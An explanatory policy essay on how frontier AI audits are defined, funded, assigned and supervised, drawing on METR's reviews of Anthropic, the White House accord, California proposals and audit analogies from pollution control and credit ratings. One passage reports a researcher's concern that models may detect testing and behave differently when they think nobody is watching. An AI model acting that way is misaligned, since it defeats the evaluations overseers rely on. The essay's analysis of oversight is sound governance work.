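# Who oversees AI auditors, and how to settle disagreements between auditors and scientists

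## What an AI audit is and who takes part in it

In an AI audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check an AI developer's safety and security claims and practices. The developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An auditor may examine a single model, the company's protection against theft, or how its managers decide whether a model is ready for release.

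Such checks are recent and largely voluntary. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said their field has no common standards for how they work with companies or what their reports include. In September 2026 six companies promised, in a voluntary White House accord, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own. That leaves two problems for anyone who designs or relies on an audit: who makes sure that auditors are competent and honest, and who decides what happens when an auditor's conclusion conflicts with the judgement of a scientist who knows the same systems.

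*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed definition of an AI audit, which combines verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An auditor does both, with deep access to non-public information, and judges the company against its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The paper's authors have a stake in the idea, as Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded a think tank to promote such audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*), and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems.

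Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), doubts that the word "audit" fits yet. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators would do more good by producing evidence, as scientists do. Brundage and colleagues concede part of this, as they find no accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against. Where the standard is loose, much of an auditor's conclusion is scientific judgement, so a competent scientist can reject it even when both sides act in good faith.

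### How an audit differs from a test, an internal audit and an inspection

A capability test measures how a system responds to questions or scenarios that the tester has chosen. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from the results about anything outside the tested settings.

A test can also be right about the model and wrong about the company, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They describe four ways to make it:

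- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so that the result no longer describes the system in use.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat runs inside software that chains many actions.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that hold the model are not, and a thief could run the stolen model without its safeguards.

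For this reason they want auditors to audit the whole company. METR does both kinds of work. In the autumn of 2026 it published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5. A month later it published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, where Anthropic makes its case about how dangerous its models are. The review is much closer to an audit than the tests are.

Internal audit is part of the company itself. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe it as a unit that reports directly to the board and has, by design, unrestricted access to internal information. A company may hire an outside firm to do the work, so internal and external audits differ in whom the auditor answers to. Internal auditors can look deeper and more often than most outsiders can, but Brundage and colleagues judge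 them too dependent on the company to give the public credible assurance by themselves.

In a government inspection, the state chooses the inspector, so the company cannot pick a friendlier one. Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators it hosts to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The comparison is weak because Anthropic chose its evaluators itself.

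### The parties

The developer, or auditee, is the company under audit. Its scientists count as a separate party because their view of a model can differ from the company's official position. An evaluator is a person or body that tests AI systems, and an auditor is an evaluator that also judges the company's claims against a standard. Accounting firms, nonprofits and security-testing firms could all do this work, alone or together. When several share an audit, Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to be responsible for all of it. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff.

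Two institutions oversee these parties. A supervisory body licenses, inspects and disciplines auditors. Brundage and colleagues urge policymakers to create such an "auditor of auditors". A regulator enforces the law against the developer. One agency could do both jobs, but whoever designs the system should define them separately, because a regulator that relies on auditors' verdicts has some reason to overlook their faults. The last party is the public, which bears the risk and has the least information. It includes the businesses, insurers and investors who act on verdicts, and scientists who work for neither the developer nor the auditor.

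### What a verdict contains

A verdict is the auditor's stated conclusion, with its scope and degree of confidence. To use a verdict, a reader needs to know what the auditor examined and over what period, what evidence the auditor saw, how sure the auditor is, and what reservations remain. Brundage and colleagues would also have the verdict include when the conclusion stops applying, because a verdict on one configuration of a model may be misleading within days of a change.

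A review from May 2026 shows why a reader should keep these parts separate. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker one, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and to Anthropic's counting one missing answer as a "no". It also criticized Anthropic for ignoring the possibility that AI speeds up research substantially before automating it fully. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. Reporting only that METR agrees the risk is very low would be accurate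 but would hide the failure of the company's argument.

Reviewers can flag conclusions that rest on non-public information, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to do throughout. Redaction, the removal of information from the published version, makes this harder. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outside readers know that the redacted evidence exists but cannot evaluate it.

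Readers should also be slow to treat an auditor's silence as approval. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with those companies had affected some judgement calls. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its core assessment. That rule is defensible, and METR deserves credit for disclosing it, but readers cannot tell from the report where METR applied it.

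### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level expresses how much confidence an audit supports, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. Brundage and colleagues estimated the costs and dates below in January 2026. They call the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the upper two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

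| Level | Typical length | Access | Cost | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the models' internals; decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
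| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, logs and training data; authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Several million dollars a year | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 an auditor can conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor accepts the company's statements largely at face value, and will miss anything the company conceals and any abilities that only skilled prompting brings out. Some evaluators get less time than even this level assumes. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Several evaluators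 have adopted a standard under which 20 or more business days are often necessary.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor might report that they repeated the company's internal tests with the same results and confirmed that the company had followed its own release procedure. This is enough to catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that the areas the auditor sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

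At AAL-3, auditors begin to address deception. With continuous monitoring and a full account of computing power, they could state that a company had not hidden any training run above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues accept that when the stakes are very high, a very suspicious party would still refuse to rely on such an audit, since the company might have tampered with the monitoring. To satisfy that party, AAL-4 would have several teams with no shared dependencies check hardware and records, and the conclusion should hold even against a rich and determined cheat. Intended uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

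They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones. METR's arrangement with Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But model architecture remains off limits, which rules out AAL-3 as they define it. Until somebody makes AAL-3 work, auditors have to assume that the company is not deliberately misleading them, and the company's own scientists are best placed to know if it is.

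### What METR's early work lacked

An audit requires more than testing a model. After METR's early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, some people thought it was the auditor of those models. METR publicly denied this, describing the work as informal pilots and research collaborations and saying that it had provided no meaningful oversight.

It gave several reasons. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Its access was also too shallow. With GPT-4, the testers saw early versions, could not train the model further for particular tasks, and never had the version that OpenAI released, which had improvements relevant to what they were testing. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final model. Finally, nobody had formally expected the findings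 to inform the decision to release. If METR had found something alarming, the companies could have kept it private and released the models anyway.

Much of this has changed. Reuters reported that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, and that METR may object to those redactions in public. The terms Reuters described cover access and publication but give METR no say over whether Anthropic trains or releases a model, so the effect of a verdict on that decision remains the least settled of METR's old complaints.

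### When auditor and scientist disagree

An auditor may warn of a danger that a scientist does not see. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) came close to this. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company scientist who rejects such a warning may well know the models better than the auditor does. But the company gains if the scientist prevails, so the scientist's argument should be examined closely rather than dismissed.

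An auditor may also clear something that a scientist thinks is dangerous. NPR reported that Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them when the models believe nobody is watching. If he is right, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks, even when the auditor has tested carefully. The rules for disputed clearances can differ from those for disputed warnings, because a mistaken clearance can harm people who had no part in the decision, while a mistaken warning wastes the company's time and money.

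A dissenting scientist's options also depend on their role. Scientists inside the company usually see the most evidence, but they work for the party with the most to lose from an unfavorable verdict. Brundage and colleagues note that safety teams face pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. A member of the audit team sees what the company has shown the auditor but may have few people to consult. For example, METR isolates its team at Anthropic even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic.

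Scientists outside both organisations can speak freely. Cotra values them because they would suffer from a catastrophe and would gain much less than company staff from faster development. But they usually have only the published text, so redactions affect them most. For example, thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while METR's October assessment estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3. An outsider who still preferred the lower estimate would struggle to show where METR went wrong without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

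Some apparent disagreements arise only because the statements cover different things. thezvi quotes Cotra, who concluded from her colleagues' assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That goes further than METR's official wording, "plausible". But METR was describing the models of mid-July, and Cotra was drawing on an October assessment, so both statements could be true.

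### The decisions a designer must take

A designer should settle the following questions before the first audit begins, because once a dispute starts, each side can see which rule would favour it. The order matters, since each answer narrows the options for later ones.

1. What does the audit cover, and at which assurance level? The cost and the necessary access follow from this.
2. Who appoints the auditor, and who pays?
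3. Who licenses auditors, inspects their work and can remove them?
4. What may the auditor see and publish, and who may redact it?
5. How will someone else check the work, for instance by having a second auditor repeat part of it with the same access?
6. When a scientist disagrees, who establishes whether the quarrel is over facts, methods or the amount of risk worth accepting?
7. How does a scientist put a dissent on record, and who must answer it?
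8. Who hears an appeal against a verdict, and does the disputed training, testing or release stop in the meantime?
9. What protects a scientist who dissents or talks to the auditor?
10. What does an auditor stand to lose for a bad audit?

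## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

At present, the company being audited usually picks the auditor, sets the fee and decides whether the same auditor returns the following year. Evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law creating a registry of AI auditors, that they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She asks what they avoid saying as a result.

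The power to dismiss the auditor deserves more attention than the source of the fee. A company has little influence over the verdict if it pays a fixed fee and cannot remove the auditor. Even when someone else pays, the company may still have influence if it can end the auditor's access.

### What an honest verdict can cost

Suppose, for illustration, that a client is worth $2 million a year to an auditor, and that an unfavourable verdict raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. Giving that verdict then costs the auditor $0.6 million in expected income (0.3 × $2 million). Suppose also that an auditor caught softening a verdict must pay a $5 million penalty. The expected penalty exceeds the lost income only if the chance of detection is above 12%. At a 5% chance the expected penalty is $0.25 million, so the auditor still gains by softening the verdict, but at 20% it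 rises to $1 million and the auditor does better by being honest.

That calculation counts only one year of fees. If the auditor could otherwise expect to keep the client for three years, the expected loss rises to $1.8 million, and the chance of detection has to exceed 36% for the expected penalty to outweigh it. Supervisors may also miss some of the bad audits they recheck. A supervisor who rechecks one audit in five and spots half of the bad ones among those detects only 10% of all bad audits. The expected penalty is then $0.5 million, less than even the one-year loss.

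A designer can raise the expected penalty or use appointment rules to reduce what an honest auditor stands to lose. If the company cannot dismiss the auditor, the 30-point loss falls towards zero and a modest penalty is enough. But an auditor with a guaranteed income can save money by doing very little work, so the designer still has to check what the auditor produces.

The main arrangements distribute these powers as follows.

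| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | Company | Company | Company |
| Company chooses, donors pay | Company | Foundations and individuals | Company, by ending access; donors, by ending grants |
| Common fund | Depends on the fund's rules | All the companies | Whoever runs the fund |
| Public assignment | Public body | Company or common fund | Public body |
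| Insurer appoints | Insurer | Company, through its premium | Insurer, though the company can change insurers |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Government, through budgets and appointments |

### The company chooses and pays

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. National Law Review describes the four layers of control to which they agreed:

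1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as people intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
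4. An independent committee of the board receives the internal and external reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they contain.

The accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how auditors should test, or whether the public sees the results. The government neither selects nor approves auditors under the accord. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting so much faith in self-policing after the year's hacking incidents.

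In December the administration and the companies added dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reported that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the first deadline is for hiring an auditor, not finishing an audit, and that a company faces no penalty for missing it. Minimum standards for the internal controls are not due until 31 January, so a company may hire its auditor before anyone has agreed on the standards for judging those controls. Managers could also appoint the auditor before the board committee has held its first review.

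This arrangement has practical advantages. A company can hire an auditor within weeks, without a new law or agency, and can pick one with the right skills and a record of keeping secrets. The company's staff may also be more forthcoming with an auditor it invited than with an inspector. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then struggle to get the support they need for deeper changes.

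The disadvantage is opinion shopping. A company can interview several auditors and hire the one whose methods seem least likely to cause trouble, or quietly drop one after a bad year. An auditor who wants to be hired again can favor the company without taking a bribe, by giving it the benefit of the doubt on close calls, which are common in AI audits. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists ties other than the fee: an assessor may own shares in the company, depend on it for most of their contracts, or hope for a job there. It also gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it was supposed to check.

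An audit system that lets companies choose their auditors can still limit the damage. Since 2002, US law has made the audit committee of a listed company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the financial auditor. The accord's fourth layer provides a committee that could do the same for AI audits. The contract could run for three years, forbid the auditor from doing other paid work for the company, and require the committee to publish its reasons if it ends the appointment early. The auditor should be free to publish a reply. None of this needs legislation. I expect it to reduce opinion shopping but not end it, because directors also gain when a profitable model is released on time.

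### The company chooses and donors pay

METR accepts no money from the AI companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, and in August it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts. The companies do give it access to their models and large amounts of free usage for its tests.

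METR refuses fees, so the calculation above about a $2 million client does not apply to it, but it still needs the companies' cooperation. Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reported. METR has also admitted that its need for good relations had affected some judgement calls. For such an evaluator, losing access is equivalent to losing a client, and a company can withdraw access without breaking a payment contract.

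Donors have their own interests. Some of METR's money comes from organisations close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes the risks of AI seriously. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* notes that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, one of the movement's founders, but adds that this does not mean the Amodeis finance METR. A critic could suspect such an evaluator of being too alarmed because of its donors or too lenient because of its personal ties. Neither suspicion proves that a verdict is wrong, but a designer should require auditors to disclose their donors and close personal ties so that readers can judge for themselves.

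Some nonprofits set different limits on funding than METR does. AVERI, Brundage's institute, had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million goal by its launch, and its funders included an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage believes these employees want more accountability. They may well want that, but many employees of AI companies also own shares in those companies. Under METR's rule, readers don't have to guess donors' motives.

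Donations can pay for early work that nobody else would fund. But they are a poor way to fund compulsory audits, because a company's legal duty to be audited should not depend on whether a foundation renews a grant.

### The companies pay into a common fund

If auditors are paid from a common fund, their income no longer depends on any single client. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Anthropic's support matters because the company would be one of the payers, but the endorsement does not commit it to any particular fund or rules.

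If a deep, continuous audit cost $5 million a year, a fund covering the accord's six signatories would need a manageable $30 million a year. Deciding who controls the fund would be harder than raising the money. If each company could direct its share to an auditor of its choice, it would still be choosing and paying its own auditor, only less visibly. If the companies ran the fund together, they could cut off money to an auditor they all disliked. According to Faisal, the administration already communicates with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That channel would be convenient for collecting money but a bad place to choose auditors.

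Companies that contribute to a voluntary fund can also threaten to withdraw. If six companies contribute equally, one that resents a verdict can take away a sixth of the budget. A legal levy prevents this. A commitment to pay for several years in advance also helps, but is less secure. The levy should be based on something like revenue or computing power rather than the number of audits, or companies will save money by having fewer audits.

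### A public body assigns the auditor

In November 2026 a panel of four experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state consider public assignment, in which officials assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting AI companies hire them. The panel also wanted the state to license auditors and to be able to revoke their licences. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the 85-page plan aims partly to ensure that auditors assess risk accurately and do not merely perform "regulatory theater".

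CalMatters reported that the panel also suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, with the proceeds going to CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Companies would apparently still pay for their audits, even if officials picked the auditors. This arrangement could work if the public body set and collected the fee. If the company negotiated the fee with its assigned auditor, it would regain some influence over the auditor. A surcharge would also make each audit more expensive, so the law would have to specify how much auditing a company must buy.

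As of early December, the proposal is nonbinding and needs legislation to take effect, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his statement to CalMatters did not mention assignment. Newsom's announcement, published in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), gave the most prominence to state standards, mandatory independent testing, shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its successors. Assignment could therefore easily drop out of the eventual bill.

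An auditor assigned to a company gains nothing by pleasing it, because the company cannot rehire them. But officials have favourites and political superiors, and could send a strict auditor to a company the government dislikes or a lenient one to a company it wants to protect. Choosing auditors at random from a published list of qualified candidates limits that power. The assigning body should have to explain in writing any departure from the random choice. It should also need a stated cause, such as incompetence or a conflict of interest, to remove an auditor before the term ends.

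### An insurer appoints

An insurer that covers a company's losses has its own reason to want an accurate audit, because it pays if the auditor misses something. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. Brundage expects insurers to move quickly on AI. He told Fortune that those covering AI developers, or businesses that rely heavily on AI, could demand an independent evaluation before writing a policy.

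However, an insurer has no direct financial reason to worry about losses above the policy's limit. California law treats an AI-driven cyberattack causing $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million would bear at most a tenth of that loss. It has even less reason to look for dangers the policy excludes. A company that dislikes the insurer's auditor can also buy cover elsewhere or go without. Insurers could usefully appoint auditors for ordinary commercial losses, such as a system failing at a bank. For this to work for catastrophic risks, the law would have to require companies to buy high cover, and it is far from clear that insurers would sell it.

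### A government institute does the audit

A government institute needs no fee from the company, and the company cannot dismiss it. The institute can also have legal powers that a private auditor lacks. It may have access to classified knowledge about weapons, which matters for judging whether a model could help someone build one.

A government can influence an auditor through budgets and appointments, and its views may change quickly. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before release. By the end of September the White House had apparently turned to corporate self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The policy may shift again, since a federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. A government also has a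 stake in a favourable verdict if it wants its national companies to lead the world or buys their products for its army.

Staffing is the other difficulty. The US AI Safety Institute once agreed to develop tests jointly with Scale AI, a private company, which would run them for developers. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise need their own costly testing facilities, which could hardly keep up with demand. Scale clearly stood to gain from this argument, but the point about cost is plausible. A government institute may do more good by examining the few most dangerous capabilities itself and repeating samples of private auditors' work than by trying to audit every developer in full.

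### The Gujarat trial

The best direct evidence on these choices comes from pollution control. Starting in 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with that regulator, that randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

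The new rules changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so that plants no longer chose them.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. It was higher than plants had typically been paying.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random 20% of the audited plants' measurements and repeated them, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their reports were accurate.

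Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59%. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on an index of several pollutants. The reductions were concentrated among the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

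Because the treated plants got all the reforms, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the back-checks, or central payment without the higher fee. The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest, but this gives only a hint of its effect, because by then auditors had also spent a year learning that the back-checks were real. A legislator who adopts random assignment without back-checks therefore cannot cite Gujarat as proof that the scheme will work.

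Emissions are also much easier to check than AI risk. A second team can put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a numerical limit, whereas much of an AI auditor's verdict is judgement. The trial supports changing auditors' incentives where their work can be checked, such as whether a company ran the tests it claims to have run or whether a test gives the same result twice. It is weaker evidence for doing so where the verdict is a judgement like "the risk is low". The plants cut their emissions because a regulator could punish them, but no comparable authority receives the audits under the White House accord.

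### What happened with credit ratings

Siegel-Singh compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when borrowers who issued bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the borrowers have usually paid for the ratings.

Moody's began charging corporate bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's also charged them, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The timing is hard to explain without the change in who paid, though the higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong.

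Discretion makes the problem worse. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralized debt obligations, securities built from pools of loans or bonds. They found that a leading agency had often adjusted ratings beyond what its own main model supported, mostly upward. Securities with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. AI auditors have even more room for such adjustments. He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* that during the boom years investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from large issuers than on similarly rated ones from small issuers, which suggests they suspected that agencies favoured big customers. The same concern applies to frontier AI auditors, whose few possible clients are all big.

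In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board to assign credit rating agencies to new structured securities. Issuers could still have bought additional ratings. Opponents feared that assigned agencies would have less reason to compete on quality and that investors would mistake assignment for official approval. Congress instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, to study the matter. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a round table the next year, but it never set up the board, so the idea was never tried. California's advisers have asked the state only to "consider" assigning auditors, so the state could also delay the idea without ever trying it.

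### Too few auditors to assign

Assigning auditors at random requires several who could do the job. In Gujarat, the state had a list of auditors who all performed similar measurements. Frontier AI has a handful of serious evaluators with different specialities, and money alone does not produce more of them. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If a lottery assigned a biology specialist to judge a company's defences against hackers, the verdict would be independent but useless.

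This is a good argument against a lottery among all licensed auditors, but it does not follow that the company should choose. A public body can divide the audit by subject and, after excluding auditors with conflicts of interest, draw only among those competent in each. If three groups can test for biological risks, it can draw one of them. If only one can assess loss of control, it can appoint that one directly. Either way, the company has no say in the appointment, so the auditor has no reason to seek its favour.

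Conflict-of-interest rules will shrink the pool of auditors further, because many evaluators used to work for the AI companies. A researcher who has just left Anthropic should not audit Anthropic, but could audit Google if they hold no shares in either. Excluding only the individual, rather than their whole organisation, leaves more evaluators available, provided that the organisation keeps the excluded person away from the work.

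Frequent rotation would also be wasteful, because an auditor may need months to learn how a company trains its models and where it keeps its records. A term of about three years, with no early dismissal except for cause, would preserve that knowledge and prevent the company from punishing the auditor for an unfavorable verdict. The body could make the draw at the start of each term and use its scarcest experts for spot checks in between.

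The shortage also comes partly from how companies now grant access. People learn to audit frontier companies by working inside them, and each company decides whom to admit. Jefferson Public Radio reported that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. If companies did so now, a public body would have more qualified auditors to choose from when it gained its powers. A common fund could help by paying for trainees and for contracts long enough to justify hiring them. Until more auditors are available, a designer can start with the part of the scheme that needs the fewest people, in which the company keeps its chosen auditor and a public body assigns a second one to recheck a sample of the work.

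## Setting up the body that licenses and supervises auditors

Before a public body can assign auditors, someone has to decide who is qualified and disqualify those who prove careless or compromised. In September 2026, California became the first American state to regulate who may carry out AI audits, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Its scheme is not yet running and gives the state only some of the powers a supervisory body needs.

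### The four powers

A supervisory body must be able to admit auditors, set standards for their work, inspect that work and withdraw a licence.

Before an auditor takes on a client, the licensing body checks that the auditor's staff have the right skills and that its owners and funders do not compromise its independence. A licence should name the subjects it covers, since most evaluators specialise. A very demanding entry test would worsen the shortage of auditors. Provisional licences could help by letting newcomers work under an experienced lead auditor.

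Standards for auditors specify, for example, how much evidence a verdict needs, which records an auditor must keep and which ties to a company disqualify an auditor. They are separate from the safety requirements for AI companies, which a legislature or regulator should set because those requirements determine how much risk the public bears.

Inspections show how an auditor actually worked, rather than how it promised to work when it applied for a licence. Inspectors need to read the auditor's working papers, question the audit team and see the confidential company material behind the verdict. The law therefore has to require both the auditor and the AI company to open their records. Without the company's records, an inspector could confirm that the auditor's file is in order but not that the evidence supports the verdict.

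The power to withdraw a licence deters auditors only if they believe the body will use it. If just three groups can test for biological risks, striking one off removes a third of the capacity, and the body will hesitate. It therefore also needs milder measures, such as barring an auditor from taking new clients, suspending its licence for one subject or requiring a second auditor to sign each verdict. It should also be able to suspend an auditor immediately after a serious security failure, since auditors may hold secrets worth stealing.

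### Who could hold them

A state agency can compel people to hand over documents and penalise those who refuse. It answers to elected officials and the courts. But civil service salaries are far below what AI companies pay, and a governor can pressure the agency's staff. An independent commission is one way to reduce that pressure. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would create such a commission to regulate frontier AI companies directly.

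Lawmakers can instead give legal powers to a private nonprofit and have a government agency approve its rules and budget. The nonprofit can pay higher salaries than a government agency and fund itself through a levy on companies. The United States uses this model for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies. The board's history shows that the nonprofit's independence depends heavily on the agency above it.

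Members of a professional association know the work best, but they would be judging their colleagues and competitors. American accountants policed themselves largely through peer review, in which one firm checks another, until the scandals of 2001 and 2002 discredited the system. AI auditors also lack the common training and examinations that older professions rely on.

An accreditation body checks laboratories and certifiers against published standards, such as ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. It is good at confirming that a laboratory follows its stated methods consistently. That suits routine security tests better than judgements about losing control of AI, which have no agreed method. Accreditation bodies usually charge the organisations they accredit, and they cannot force an AI company to cooperate.

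An industry group has money, expertise and quick access to the companies. However, if AI companies licensed their own auditors through such a group, they could exclude a strict auditor from the whole market, which no single company can do today. The group could still contribute technical drafts and incident reports.

Inspecting auditors and withdrawing their licenses require legal force, so an agency or a government-approved nonprofit should hold both powers. It can use an accreditation body's checks when admitting auditors and ask professionals to draft standards, as long as it makes the final decision itself.

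### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to be registered with California's Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency handles much of the state government's internal administration.

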